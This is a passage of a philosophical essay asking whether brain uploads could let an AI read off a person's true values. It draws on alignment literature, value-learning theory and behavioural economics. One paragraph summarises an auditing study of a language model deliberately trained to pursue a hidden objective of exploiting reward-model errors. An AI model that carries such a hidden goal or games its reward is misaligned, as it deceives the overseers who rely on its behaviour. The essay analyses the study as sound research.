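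One reviewer of the preprint called it a clear proof that a model can match outputs without copying the internal workings. The same reviewer doubted the result was meaningless, since worms also move rhythmically and the trained network may have used that rhythm. Another complained that the team had not tried replacing the worm's wiring with random connections, which would have shown whether the wiring mattered. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, acknowledged in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

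*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks for better evidence, such as whether the model showed the pattern of activity that real flies use to track which way they are facing. An upload of Joan would have to pass many such tests before anyone relied on its internal workings.

### Looking up a stored value

Suppose Joan's upload passes them all. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on LessWrong, mentions that emulations might provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but doesn't pursue the idea. In the simplest version, Joan's brain stores how much she values things, so the AI only has to find the right place and read the number.

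Some devices do work like this. An electronic thermostat stores its target temperature as a number, and an engineer who found the right part of its memory could read it. An older kind uses a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. This thermostat may keep the room at the same temperature, but it contains no such number. Its target depends on the metals, the shape of the strip and the position of the switch. An engineer could still calculate the target, but only by understanding how the thermostat works.

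Joan's values could resemble either thermostat. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a feature researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the model is being sycophantic. He points out that a system can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, since sycophancy may just be a tendency in its behaviour. Similarly, Joan may be loyal to her sister even if nothing in her brain represents loyalty. Her loyalty could consist of what she notices about her sister, what she remembers and what she can't bring herself to do.

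A brain also couldn't store a separate value for everything a person might be offered. If someone invented crisps that don't cause heavy mornings, Joan would have no stored value for them. When she first saw a packet, she would have to work out whether she wanted it, perhaps from memories of crisps and of mornings. Her answer might depend on which memories came to mind first. The AI couldn't look up a preference she hadn't formed yet, so it would have to run the copy or understand how the copy forms new preferences.

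Even the values Joan does have are mostly inactive at any given moment. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active now, from dispositional ones, which could become active. In an artificial neural network, unit activity would encode occurrent attitudes, and connection strengths would encode dispositional ones. An AI that paused Joan's copy while it was brushing its teeth might find no activity concerning her sister.

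The brain may nonetheless store values. An upload would let an AI measure the known value signals exactly, but somebody would still have to decide whether wanting or liking counts as valuing.

### Running the copy many times

An AI could put the copy in Joan's kitchen at nine in the evening a thousand times, resetting the copy's memory after each run. It could add a visit from her sister, take away the fruit or offer the new crisps. Nobody could collect this much evidence from Joan herself, and the evidence would include situations that never arise in her life.

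Some of these experiments would be impossible with a living person. For instance, the AI could investigate whether Joan's 27 fruit nights in 100 are errors or changes of taste by restarting the copy from the same state 100 times. Real neurons behave partly at random, so a faithful copy's neurons would too, and the random events in them would differ each time.

If the copy chose fruit in about 27 of those runs, the variation would come from chance events during the evening. If it always made the same choice from the same state but chose differently on different evenings, the variation would come from something that differed between the evenings, such as how well Joan had slept. Changing tastes would then be a more plausible explanation, although poor sleep might affect her self-control instead.

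The AI could also test whether Joan orders fruit a day ahead only because she has forgotten how much she enjoys crisps. It could give the copy one crisp just before the copy orders. If the copy still ordered fruit as often as before, forgetting would be a poor explanation.

These experiments would be very useful to an AI that already made roughly the same assumptions people make when they interpret each other. They wouldn't help an AI without those assumptions, because they produce only more behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who already knows Joan's whole policy. A million runs of the copy would bring a real AI closer to knowing that policy, but couldn't provide any information beyond it.

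Questioning the copy has the same limitation. Its answers would be Joan's answers, including those she gives to sound respectable. (Letting the copy reflect at length and then decide for her is a different proposal, since the AI would no longer be trying to work out her values for itself.)

Uploading may also be morally harmful. Catherine Liang, another of the researchers in the McGovern article, warns that it would raise questions about consent and the legal rights of digital minds. If the copy is conscious, an AI that runs it through a thousand miserable evenings to see what it does may make it suffer each time.

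### Alice's two algorithms

The theorem treats a person as a rule that turns situations into actions, so it can't distinguish between two people who always do the same things for different reasons. Someone who could look inside them might be able to tell them apart. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong lists direct access to a person's internal model as one way to learn how she judges a situation. He notes that two algorithms can produce the same outputs using different models.

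His example is the poker hand in which Alice calls Bob's bet, either because she wants his money and expects to win or because she wants to please him and expects to lose. Armstrong writes Alice as a short program, which first estimates her chance of winning:

estimate = a × h₁(the cards) + (1 − a) × h₂(Bob's manner)

Here h₁ is her chance of winning if Bob's hand is random. He could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one of them beats her, so h₁ is about 0.999. The second part, h₂, is her chance of winning as estimated from Bob's behaviour. He seems very confident, so suppose h₂ is 0.2. The number a determines how much she relies on each.

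In one version of the program, a is 1 and Alice calls if the estimate is above 0.5. The estimate is 0.999, so she calls. In another, a is 0 and she calls if the estimate is below 0.5. The estimate is 0.2, so she calls here too. If Alice played only this one hand, the two versions would have the same policy, and no one could tell them apart by watching her play. But anyone who read the code would say that the first Alice is trying to win and the second is trying to lose.

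This is an advance on behaviour and the best argument for direct access. It gets around the theorem because the code contains information that the policy doesn't. Armstrong then points out a weakness in his own example: the reader has been relying on his labels. In the code, h₂ is a number that falls when Bob looks confident, and the code doesn't establish that this number estimates Alice's chance of winning. If Alice thinks that Bob is a habitual bluffer, a low number could mark a hand that she expects to win, and the second version would then be calling in order to win, with the same code and output.

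To find out what h₂ means, we would have to see how it connects to everything else. Suppose it changes after each hand, once Bob has shown his cards, in a way that makes it predict the winner better. Or suppose it also depends on Alice's cards and rises when they are good. Either would be decent evidence that it estimates her chance of winning. This evidence comes from h₂'s connections to other parts, so a more detailed mind might be easier to interpret than a five-line program.

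Armstrong's second example shows how this could work when someone is very bad at what she is trying to do. Alice and Bob are teammates in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which word on the table it refers to. The words left are "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice". Bob says "Aquatic", and Alice picks "New York", which is on the coast, because in her model of how Bob associates words it is closest to "Aquatic". Her model also gets worse every time she learns something new about him.

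From this alone, we might conclude that Alice wants to lose. But if the faulty part belongs to a much larger model of Bob, which becomes active whenever she sees or thinks about him and is accurate about most other things, it is much more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing. Her behaviour in the game would be the same in both cases.

A number that is clearly attached to an outcome also has to be interpreted. Some programs store rewards and choose the option with the highest number, while others store penalties and choose the lowest. If an AI found −1 attached to crisps in Joan's copy, it couldn't tell whether she likes them without knowing how the rest of her brain uses the number. If the number led her to eat crisps, the AI could conclude that it is a penalty and she likes them, or that it is a reward and she reliably acts against her own wishes. The first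 conclusion is plainly more sensible, but it assumes that people mostly pursue what they value.

Armstrong accepts that some assumption is necessary. In the comments on a companion post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he suggests looking for proto-preferences. People form mental models of real and imagined situations and label some of the possibilities in them as better or worse. A model together with its label is a proto-preference. His normative assumption is that a person's real preferences result from combining her proto-preferences in a suitable way, which includes respecting her preferences about her own preferences.

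A critic in the same discussion asks how the AI would know which models and labels belong to the person. When Joan wonders whether her sister would like the last packet, she forms a model of her sister that includes her likes and dislikes. An AI that collected every label in Joan's head would count her sister's tastes among Joan's own. The AI would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, but that people's attitudes to their own reflexes do.

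The critic's other worry is that an AI adopting Joan's models along with her labels would also adopt her mistakes. If she has false ideas about engineering, the AI would build things as badly as she would. Armstrong replies that a model such as "if someone is drowning, I should help them" uses vague categories whose central cases are clear. Once the AI understands those categories, it can help the drowning person by methods Joan has never heard of. This seems right for drowning, but unusual cases are harder, and a powerful AI would create many of them. The critic is still more optimistic about this approach to value learning than any other, provided that cognitive science gets much better.

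### Getting from physical facts to desires

Lewis (1974) discusses a very similar problem in *Radical interpretation*. He imagines that we have to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means by his words. We start with no knowledge of any of these, but we know everything about Karl as a physical system, including the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and how one physical fact about him depends on another. An upload wouldn't supply all of that physical information.

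Lewis's solution relies on several principles that connect physical facts to mental ones. The Principle of Charity requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what we would in his place, assuming that he learns from evidence as we do and shares our most basic values. The Rationalization Principle requires his beliefs and desires to make sense of what he does. Other principles link what he thinks to what he says. Lewis's preferred method first uses the physical facts to find out how Karl behaves and what evidence he has had during his life. So although Lewis allows himself to know about every particle in Karl's brain, he starts from the kind of information an outside observer could collect.

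Both principles are normative assumptions, and they could give different answers about Joan. Rationalization suggests that she wants the crisps, since she eats them. Charity might suggest that she doesn't, if most people in her place would care more about tomorrow morning. But Charity also assumes much of what the AI is supposed to discover. It works worst for people whose basic values are unusual, who probably most need an accurate interpreter. When the interpreter is an AI, somebody also has to tell it whose values to treat as "ours".

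In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only one of his kind. If other people matter to interpreting Karl, one upload may not be enough. The AI might have to study many brains to learn what a state usually does in people before it could work out what that state means in Joan.

Joan's brain may well determine what she values, whether or not anyone can find out what that is. But an AI can't act on a fact merely because her brain contains it, so anyone who wants to use the upload also needs a method for reading her values from it.

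The reader who compared values to computer files argued that finding the values in a simulated person is the same type of problem as finding the files in a simulated computer. An exact simulation of every transistor in Joan's laptop would contain her shopping list, but no transistor would be labelled. The laptop may have split the list into pieces and stored them in different places, with a separate index recording their order. It also encodes letters as numbers. Someone who knew these conventions could find the list quickly.

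Someone who didn't know them could run the simulation and open the file viewer. The reader concedes that this also takes some interpretation, because we would have to specify what counts as a click in the simulation and how to turn a pattern of light on the screen into a file. Still, the comparison makes direct access sound quite achievable, since people often recover files from broken computers.

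They can do so because engineers designed the conventions and wrote them down. Evolution and experience shaped Joan's brain, and no documentation of its conventions exists. The nearest equivalent to opening the file viewer is asking Joan what she values, but that gives only her stated preference, which the upload was meant to improve on.

Chalmers connects Lewis's problem to current research on AI. He proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would take a full description of an AI system's computations, with relevant facts about its surroundings, and list what the AI believes, wants and intends over time. An entry in Joan's log might record that she wants a quiet half hour and is 80% confident that crisps will improve it. This would be useful because it would show that she wants the crisps as a means to a better half hour.

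Researchers already have ways to find concepts inside neural networks, but concepts alone wouldn't be enough for a log. If "crisps" and "tomorrow" are both active in Joan's copy, she may be planning to eat crisps tomorrow or worrying that eating them tonight will spoil tomorrow morning. Even if the AI could identify the complete thought, it would still need to know whether Joan believed it, wanted it to be true or was just considering it.

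According to Chalmers, most theories of what gives a mental state its content rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about whatever it reliably correlates with. For example, a neuron that responds to edges at a particular angle carries information about those edges. A state's use is what it makes the system do. Alice's h₂ carries information about Bob's manner, and its use is to make her call or fold, but as we saw, neither fact settles whether she is trying to win. Chalmers says that theories based on information work well for perception and less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while theories based on use often leave the content undetermined. He concludes that nobody has anything close to a complete theory.

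The difficulty is worse for goals than for beliefs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a simple program, called a probe, to tell from the network's activity whether a certain square held a black tile. When they altered the activity to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But to train the probe, the researchers had to know where the tiles were.

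A probe for goals would need examples in which somebody already knew what the system wanted. Chalmers writes that it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without such independent information. Interpretability research has produced new methods since his paper, and an advanced AI might invent far better ones, but the AI would still need some evidence about Joan's goals to tell whether a method was working. The obvious evidence is what she says and does.

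Her surroundings may matter too. According to the most popular theories, what a thought is about depends partly on the world outside the head. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves exactly like water. A person there could have a brain identical to Joan's and still be thinking about something else when she thought "water". Similarly, Joan wants a particular woman, her sister, to be happy, but a scan of Joan's brain might not identify that woman. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or making do with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". That seems adequate for most purposes, but the upload alone is then an incomplete source of information even about what Joan wants.

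### Tests on systems that people can fully inspect

If complete access to a system were enough to understand it, researchers should be able to understand a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, much as neuroscientists map a brain. This produced an exact simulation of the chip. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on it and tested whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how the chip worked.

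They first disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, and a few affected only *Donkey Kong*. It would be a mistake to conclude that those few were specifically for *Donkey Kong*, because they carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to need. An AI could make the same mistake if it found that disabling certain neurons in Joan's copy stopped her eating crisps, and concluded that those neurons were specifically for eating crisps.

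Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly responsible for it. An analysis of all the transistors together found signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording could recognise these only because they already knew what to look for. They concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not come close to explaining how the chip processes information.

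The experiment rules out the idea that enough data will make a system's workings obvious. The chip is also far simpler than a brain, with one type of transistor instead of hundreds of types of neuron. But the experiment doesn't show that complete access is useless. Engineers understand this chip very well, so it can be understood, and Jonas and Kording admit that simpler programs than video games might have made the experiments more informative. They also used the methods of 2017, and a much more capable AI might succeed where those failed.

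Even a perfect understanding of the processor's wiring wouldn't have revealed the aim of *Donkey Kong*, because the rules of the game are in the instructions that the processor reads from memory.

A test on a language model had more encouraging results. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the reward models used to train chatbots, including exploiting their supposed mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate where it doesn't belong. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

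This supports the view that people can't always tell what a system is aiming at from its behaviour alone, and that they can find out with more access. It is weaker evidence that looking inside a mind made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the documents that had taught the model about those mistakes. Joan has no such archive. The researchers had also deliberately given their model one objective, so the teams had something definite to find.

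## Whether there are reflective values to find, and whether a copy could find them

The teams that audited the language model were looking for an objective that researchers had put there, but nobody has put one in Joan. If she has never thought carefully about how crisps fit with her health and her evenings, there may be no single conclusion she would reach if she did. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

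### What a better-informed self would want

The economist Harsanyi distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed ones in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He thought that morality should aim at satisfying preferences, but not always the ones people show. He held that someone's true preferences are those she would have if she were fully informed and perfectly logical.

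In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton added a refinement, using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so clear liquids would help him and milk would make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, rather than what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because a fully informed person has different needs. For example, if Joan knew everything about nutrition, she would have no use for a book on it, but she might well want the actual Joan to read one.

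Such views are appealing because something that could not move Joan would hardly be good for her. But her present motives may depend on ignorance and confusion, so it seems sensible to ask what would move her if she were informed and thinking clearly.

Yudkowsky similarly proposes that AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. If Fred knew more, his request for box A would become a wish for box B. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. If Fred were more the person he wishes he were, he wouldn't want to kill Steve. Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people change through contact with others, and the AI shouldn't model who someone would become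 alone in a padded cell.

He expects the results to be uncertain and suggests some rough measures of that uncertainty. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Joan would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to her as she is now. She would agree at once that she'd like crisps that don't spoil her mornings. She might need years of education before accepting some other conclusion about her life, and she couldn't understand a sufficiently distant one at all.

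The AI would need much stronger evidence to act than to hold back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When there is too much spread and muddle, an early version of the AI should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down.

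So his proposal doesn't assume that everyone has settled reflective values. In one version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. If he spent years learning enough to program one, he would probably write different AIs in different possible futures.

### No single place to judge from

A fully informed Joan may be impossible, because one mind can't hold all the information she would need. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) examines the ideal of a bird's-eye point of view, from which a person would know what it would be like to live each of her possible lives. Suppose Joan could become a nun or a nightclub singer. To know what it's like to live as a nun, she may need the nun's faith. But while she has that faith, she can't know what it's like to live as a singer without it.

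David Sobel had raised related objections in 1994. He doubts that an adviser would give good advice after living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. Recovering so many memories at once might drive her mad. If it didn't, she might see Joan's ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Joan would be better off dead.

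One response is for an AI to simulate many versions of Joan instead of a single adviser. They would start at different ages, develop along different paths, and vote and trade in a kind of parliament. But somebody would have to allocate the seats. If 60 of the 100 delegates had developed in convents and 40 in nightclubs, the votes would largely reflect how the designers had chosen the paths.

Another response is to skip the advisers. If informed people prefer some lives because they contain more fun, intimacy, knowledge or autonomy, an AI could look for these goods directly. This avoids the strange advisers, but it replaces Joan's judgement with a list of goods much like Butlin's, and she might reasonably ask who wrote it.

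The objections are strongest for choices between whole lives. Joan already knows what crisps taste like and what a heavy morning feels like, so she probably doesn't need to have been a nun to choose between them. An AI that extrapolated her values only a short distance would avoid most of the objections, but it would also be less useful to her.

### Removing the errors

Behavioural economists often hope to recover people's real preferences by removing the errors from their choices. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this assumes every person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, who can act only through a faulty psychological shell.

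They consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with unlimited memory, attention and self-control, he might still feel more drawn to whatever was at the front, without holding a false belief or making a mistake in reasoning. His preference would then still depend on the display after his errors were removed. Ludwig and colleagues measure errors against the choice a person would make after careful thought, but this customer has no single such choice.

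The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out what they prefer while answering the question. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals. In one example, people consider a bet with an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and another with a 1/9 chance of winning $40. Most choose the first when asked which they would rather play, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most ask more for the second. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. An observer trying to learn which bet they really preferred would have to decide which answer to trust.

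Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec went further in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), which describes the experiment with social security numbers. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might really have to buy something. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers to the fifth with the highest.

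| Product | Average bid, lowest numbers | Average bid, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Those with the highest numbers bid between about two and three and a half times as much. The students still agreed on some rankings. For instance, nearly all valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the rare wine above an ordinary one. An AI could have learned these rankings from their bids, but it would have been wrong to treat the dollar amounts as facts about how much each student valued a keyboard. The same caution applies to value decoders that researchers train on bids for snacks.

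The size of the effect is doubtful. Each fifth contained only about 11 students, and Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak anchoring when they ran similar experiments with common goods. People also have little reason to settle in advance what a trackball is worth to them. Joan might bid an arbitrary amount for one and still have firm views about her sister.

### Values that don't form a ranking

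Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct their preferences, but they don't conclude that those preferences are arbitrary. They think people construct them from reasons and values, so an AI should try to understand those. When Joan leaves her sister the last packet, she may be thinking that taking it would be greedy. Philosophers call "greedy" a thick evaluative concept because it both describes an action and criticises it. An AI that understood what Joan means by "greedy" might know what to do about a shared inheritance, which it couldn't work out from how she ranks snacks alone.

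Her values might also not combine into a ranking at all. Suppose Joan could take a job abroad or stay near her sister, and thinks that neither option is better. If this meant they were equally good, a slightly better job would have to win:

if u(job) = u(staying), then u(job + £100 a year) > u(staying)

But Joan may think that the extra £100 makes no difference, and that neither option is better even now. A utility function that gives each option a single number, and counts more money as better, can't represent her view. A function that gives each option a separate number for each value at stake could. It is hard to disprove that Joan has an exact ranking and just doesn't know it, but there seems to be little reason to believe this beyond the convenience of having one number.

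Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks and situations where people are willing to trade one value off against another. They propose that a general assistant should follow standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences. Joan's assistant could then help her think about the job and her sister without first ranking them. But people would have to agree on what a good assistant does, and they may disagree about that as much as about anything else.

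This criticism has not yet had much effect on the field, at least according to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They decided to record whether each paper defined values only after noticing how few did. Their sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because it includes only papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works on training AI with human feedback.

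### What a scan leaves open

Suppose an AI runs Joan's upload through a week of reading about diet 100 times, and the upload decides to give up crisps in 95 of the runs. The AI also runs it 100 times through a week of conversation with friends who love food, and in 90 of those runs it decides to keep eating crisps. Each procedure gives a fairly predictable answer, so neither has much of what Yudkowsky calls spread. The runs show what Joan would decide after each kind of week, but not which kind of week should count. Her past behaviour reveals even less, unless she has already lived through both.

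So there may be many facts about what Joan would want after different kinds of reflection, but no single fact about what she would want on reflection. The reading material, the friends and the decision to stop after a week all come from outside her brain, so a scan of her brain today can't contain a result that depends on them.

This matters only when reasonable procedures disagree, and on many questions they probably don't. It is hard to imagine a week of reading or conversation that would make Joan want her sister to suffer. An AI could treat a conclusion as much safer to act on if many different procedures lead to it, although somebody would still have to choose which procedures to try.

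Yudkowsky suggests that the person's own wishes should govern the extrapolation, so we would ask Joan how she wants to reflect. This is a sensible start, but it may not settle the matter. The copy might spend a week reading and be convinced that reading is the best way to decide such things, or spend it with friends and be equally convinced that talking is. Both methods would then pass a test of whether the copy approves of the method it used.

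The designers' own errors could also affect the result. In a thought experiment on the Alignment Forum, researchers who believe in astrology want to let a copy of someone grow wise in a simulated world. They adjust the simulation until it fits what they regard as common sense. After living there for ages, the copy believes that the planets govern people's lives, which is true in the simulation.

### Letting the copy decide

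If the answer depends on the reflection, an AI could let a copy of the person do the reflecting instead of trying to extract their values. Alignment researchers call this kind of approach indirect normativity, which means specifying a procedure that would produce a goal rather than specifying the goal itself.

Christiano described one such procedure in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). It begins with a precise mathematical model of one person's brain, inferred from measurements. It then defines an imaginary environment where that person has a computer of unlimited power and as much time as she needs. She has to produce a utility function, and the AI's goal is to maximise whatever function she would produce. The AI couldn't run this whole process, but it could reason about the likely outcome, as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to calculate. For example,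 it could be fairly sure that she wouldn't want it to kill everyone.

The attraction of using a copy of Joan is that nobody has to separate her values from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is no obstacle, because the copy can think without anyone dividing Joan into a reward function and a planner. The AI only needs a model that responds as she would, and data about behaviour and brains are much better suited to building one than to separating values from mistakes.

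The normative assumptions remain, however. The designers have to decide how long the copy should think, what it can read and whom it can talk to, and then treat its final answer as authoritative. Leaving a person alone with a computer is also uncomfortably close to the padded cell that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, though she might use the computer to simulate other people.

### Whether a good enough model becomes an upload

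In the 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth, a computer science PhD student at the University of Waterloo, suggests that an upload is essentially the only kind of more capable agent that could be closely aligned with a person. He divides the idea into claims about whether an upload is enough and whether it is necessary.

| Claim | Meaning | How far he accepts it |
|---|---|---|
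| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical upload cares at least a little about its original | Confidently |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of serving only the wishes she had before the upload | As roughly true of some people |
| Weak upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an upload of her is at its core, explicitly or not | At least in his own case |
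| Strong upload necessity | Nothing except an upload could be a perfectly aligned successor | As a very strong claim, but reasonably plausible |

The necessity claims connect uploading with learning from behaviour. Wyeth thinks that an AI playing an assistance game with Joan may have to model her so thoroughly to predict her preferences across a vast range of tasks that the model becomes an upload, even though it never needs to know how she bends her wrist when flossing. *De-Facto Uploading*, a short forum post, makes a similar argument. People are slow to answer questions, so an aligned AI would come to rely on a model of its user. What the user values depends on the context, so the model would have to include much of her memory and experience, and in the limit it would be an upload.

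The argument is plausible for an AI with unlimited responsibilities, but it depends heavily on the phrase "in the limit". An AI that only buys snacks can use a far simpler model. Even a very powerful AI might reach the point where improving its model would hardly ever change its decisions, long before the model was a copy of anyone.

Wyeth also argues from the content of people's values. He wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and wouldn't be satisfied if someone else solved them. Values like this refer to the person who has them, so he thinks they can be about as complicated as that person's mind. He accepts that a selfless altruist might be an exception, because an upload of another altruist might serve her values just as well.

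One reader objected that any powerful AI would learn to model the people it dealt with, whether or not it cared about them. A swindler may understand his victim very well. Wyeth replied that having a model of someone is different from making it central to one's decisions. This seems right, but there are at least two ways to make it central. The AI could examine the model to find out what Joan values, but then it faces all the problems of interpreting an upload. Or it could do whatever the model decides, in which case the copy is in charge and nobody has read Joan's values.

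The sufficiency claims have a different weakness. *3. Uploading* points out that uploads are not aligned with humans or with each other, because humans aren't aligned with one another. An upload could still be perfectly loyal to its original, but that would do little to reassure the original's enemies. Wyeth would upload many people and rely on them to enforce norms against the dangerous ones, as people do now.

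### Learning a copy without a scanner

Nobody can scan a human brain well enough to upload it, so Wyeth proposes to make a copy by imitation, training a system to predict what a person will do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each is wrong. Wyeth is less confident that imitation with very large neural networks is safe.

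His main worry comes from Yudkowsky's argument about an alien actress. A model of Joan's brain can produce something she might do in one run, but estimating how likely each of her possible actions is might take many runs or a cleverer method. Imitators usually learn by assigning such probabilities, so training might produce a mind more intelligent than Joan that is very good at playing her. It would match her in familiar situations, but nobody could be sure what it would do in new ones.

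Wyeth suggests making the prediction easier by giving the system recordings from the person's brain. With up-to-date recordings, the system could just detect a choice she had already made, so he would supply progressively older ones during training. The system would then have to learn how her thoughts develop. This approach uses brain data to build a copy, without requiring anyone to identify which signal represents value. The proposal is untested, and he notes that it would need a tightly controlled environment so that the system had to predict only the person and not the world around her.

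### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who has long written about metaethics and AI, objected in the comments that the plan depends on the unresolved philosophical question of whether there are facts about the right way to turn people's emotions, drives and conflicting intuitions into consistent preferences. If there are, an AI could in principle use those facts without running a copy of anyone. A copy might even do worse, because it might never discover them or might not care to look. If there are no such facts, a person's real values may just be whatever she would settle on after thinking, and running her mind might be the only way to find out what that is.

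Wyeth thinks the second view is basically right, but he isn't sure that even one person's values always settle into a unique state. He guesses that the outcome depends on the person's environment. If this guess is correct, a copy would develop one of several sets of values Joan could have had, rather than discover her reflective values.

Dai doubts that anyone should base a plan for AI on a metaethical view, since philosophers disagree and are unlikely to reach agreement in time. Wyeth answers that his plan would work on either view, as long as some uploads can work out what they should value or build an AI that does. He says they will have plenty of time to do this once the immediate danger from AI has passed. If none of them can, he thinks the situation would be close to hopeless anyway.

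Dai also fears that people with the resources of entire stars might do terrible things or waste nearly all of the potential. Choosing philosophically competent people for the first uploads would help, but they wouldn't represent everyone else. He expects, for example, that far too many of them would be atheists. Wyeth agrees that preventing cruelty would be a serious challenge, and notes that societies with laws against cruelty to animals also have factory farms. He is less worried about losing 10–20% of what the future could contain, because he aims to prevent extinction.

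Wyeth and Dai are partly answering different questions. Wyeth mainly wants people to survive, and a copy that cares about them may be enough for that, whatever it eventually concludes. Dai wants to know whether the conclusion would be right, and the plan includes no independent way to check.

Dai also objects that some people want to be powerful or clever themselves and wouldn't be satisfied if a copy were. Joan, for example, may want to be someone who keeps her resolutions, and an upload that has given up crisps doesn't make her one.

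### Copies that drift

Even a perfect copy begins to differ from its original as soon as it runs. If the copy representing Joan ran 100 times faster than she does, then after about 37 days it would have ten years of experiences that she hadn't shared.

Wyeth expects this to be a problem. Unless someone takes deliberate measures, the copy would have to keep studying its original just to know what she wanted, and he suspects that strong alignment would usually decay into the weak kind. The change itself doesn't trouble him much, because people mostly endorse how their values develop. A commenter replied that this is largely because people already have the new values when they endorse them, and doubts that their earlier selves would approve nearly as often.

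Drift is a particular problem for proposals that ask a copy to deliberate, because the copy is meant to change its mind. If it returns after a subjective century with opinions that horrify Joan, it may have understood something she hasn't, or it may just have become a different person. Yudkowsky's idea of distance would at least give the AI a reason to be cautious, but it wouldn't show which had happened.

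Short runs would limit the problem. Wyeth mentions running an upload for only 20 seconds at a time, to warn the original when she is about to take a step in her reasoning that she would soon regret. A copy 20 seconds ahead of Joan would hardly have time to become a different person, but it would also have very little time to reflect.

### How good behavioural copies are now

Researchers already build rough copies of individuals by giving a language model information about a person and asking it to answer as she would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this with 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed each person for two hours about her life and opinions. The language model used the transcript to predict her answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

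The copies gave the right answer about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The researchers divide the first figure by the second and report an accuracy of 85%, compared with about 71% for copies based only on demographic facts such as age and sex. The copies were less accurate in economic games, where the corresponding measure, based on correlations, was 0.66.

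If nearly a fifth of someone's answers change within two weeks, some of those answers were probably careless, and others may have been opinions she formed on the spot. Dividing a predictor's accuracy by 81%, the share of answers that stayed the same, is a fair way to judge the predictor, but it treats both kinds of change as a limit on what there is to predict.

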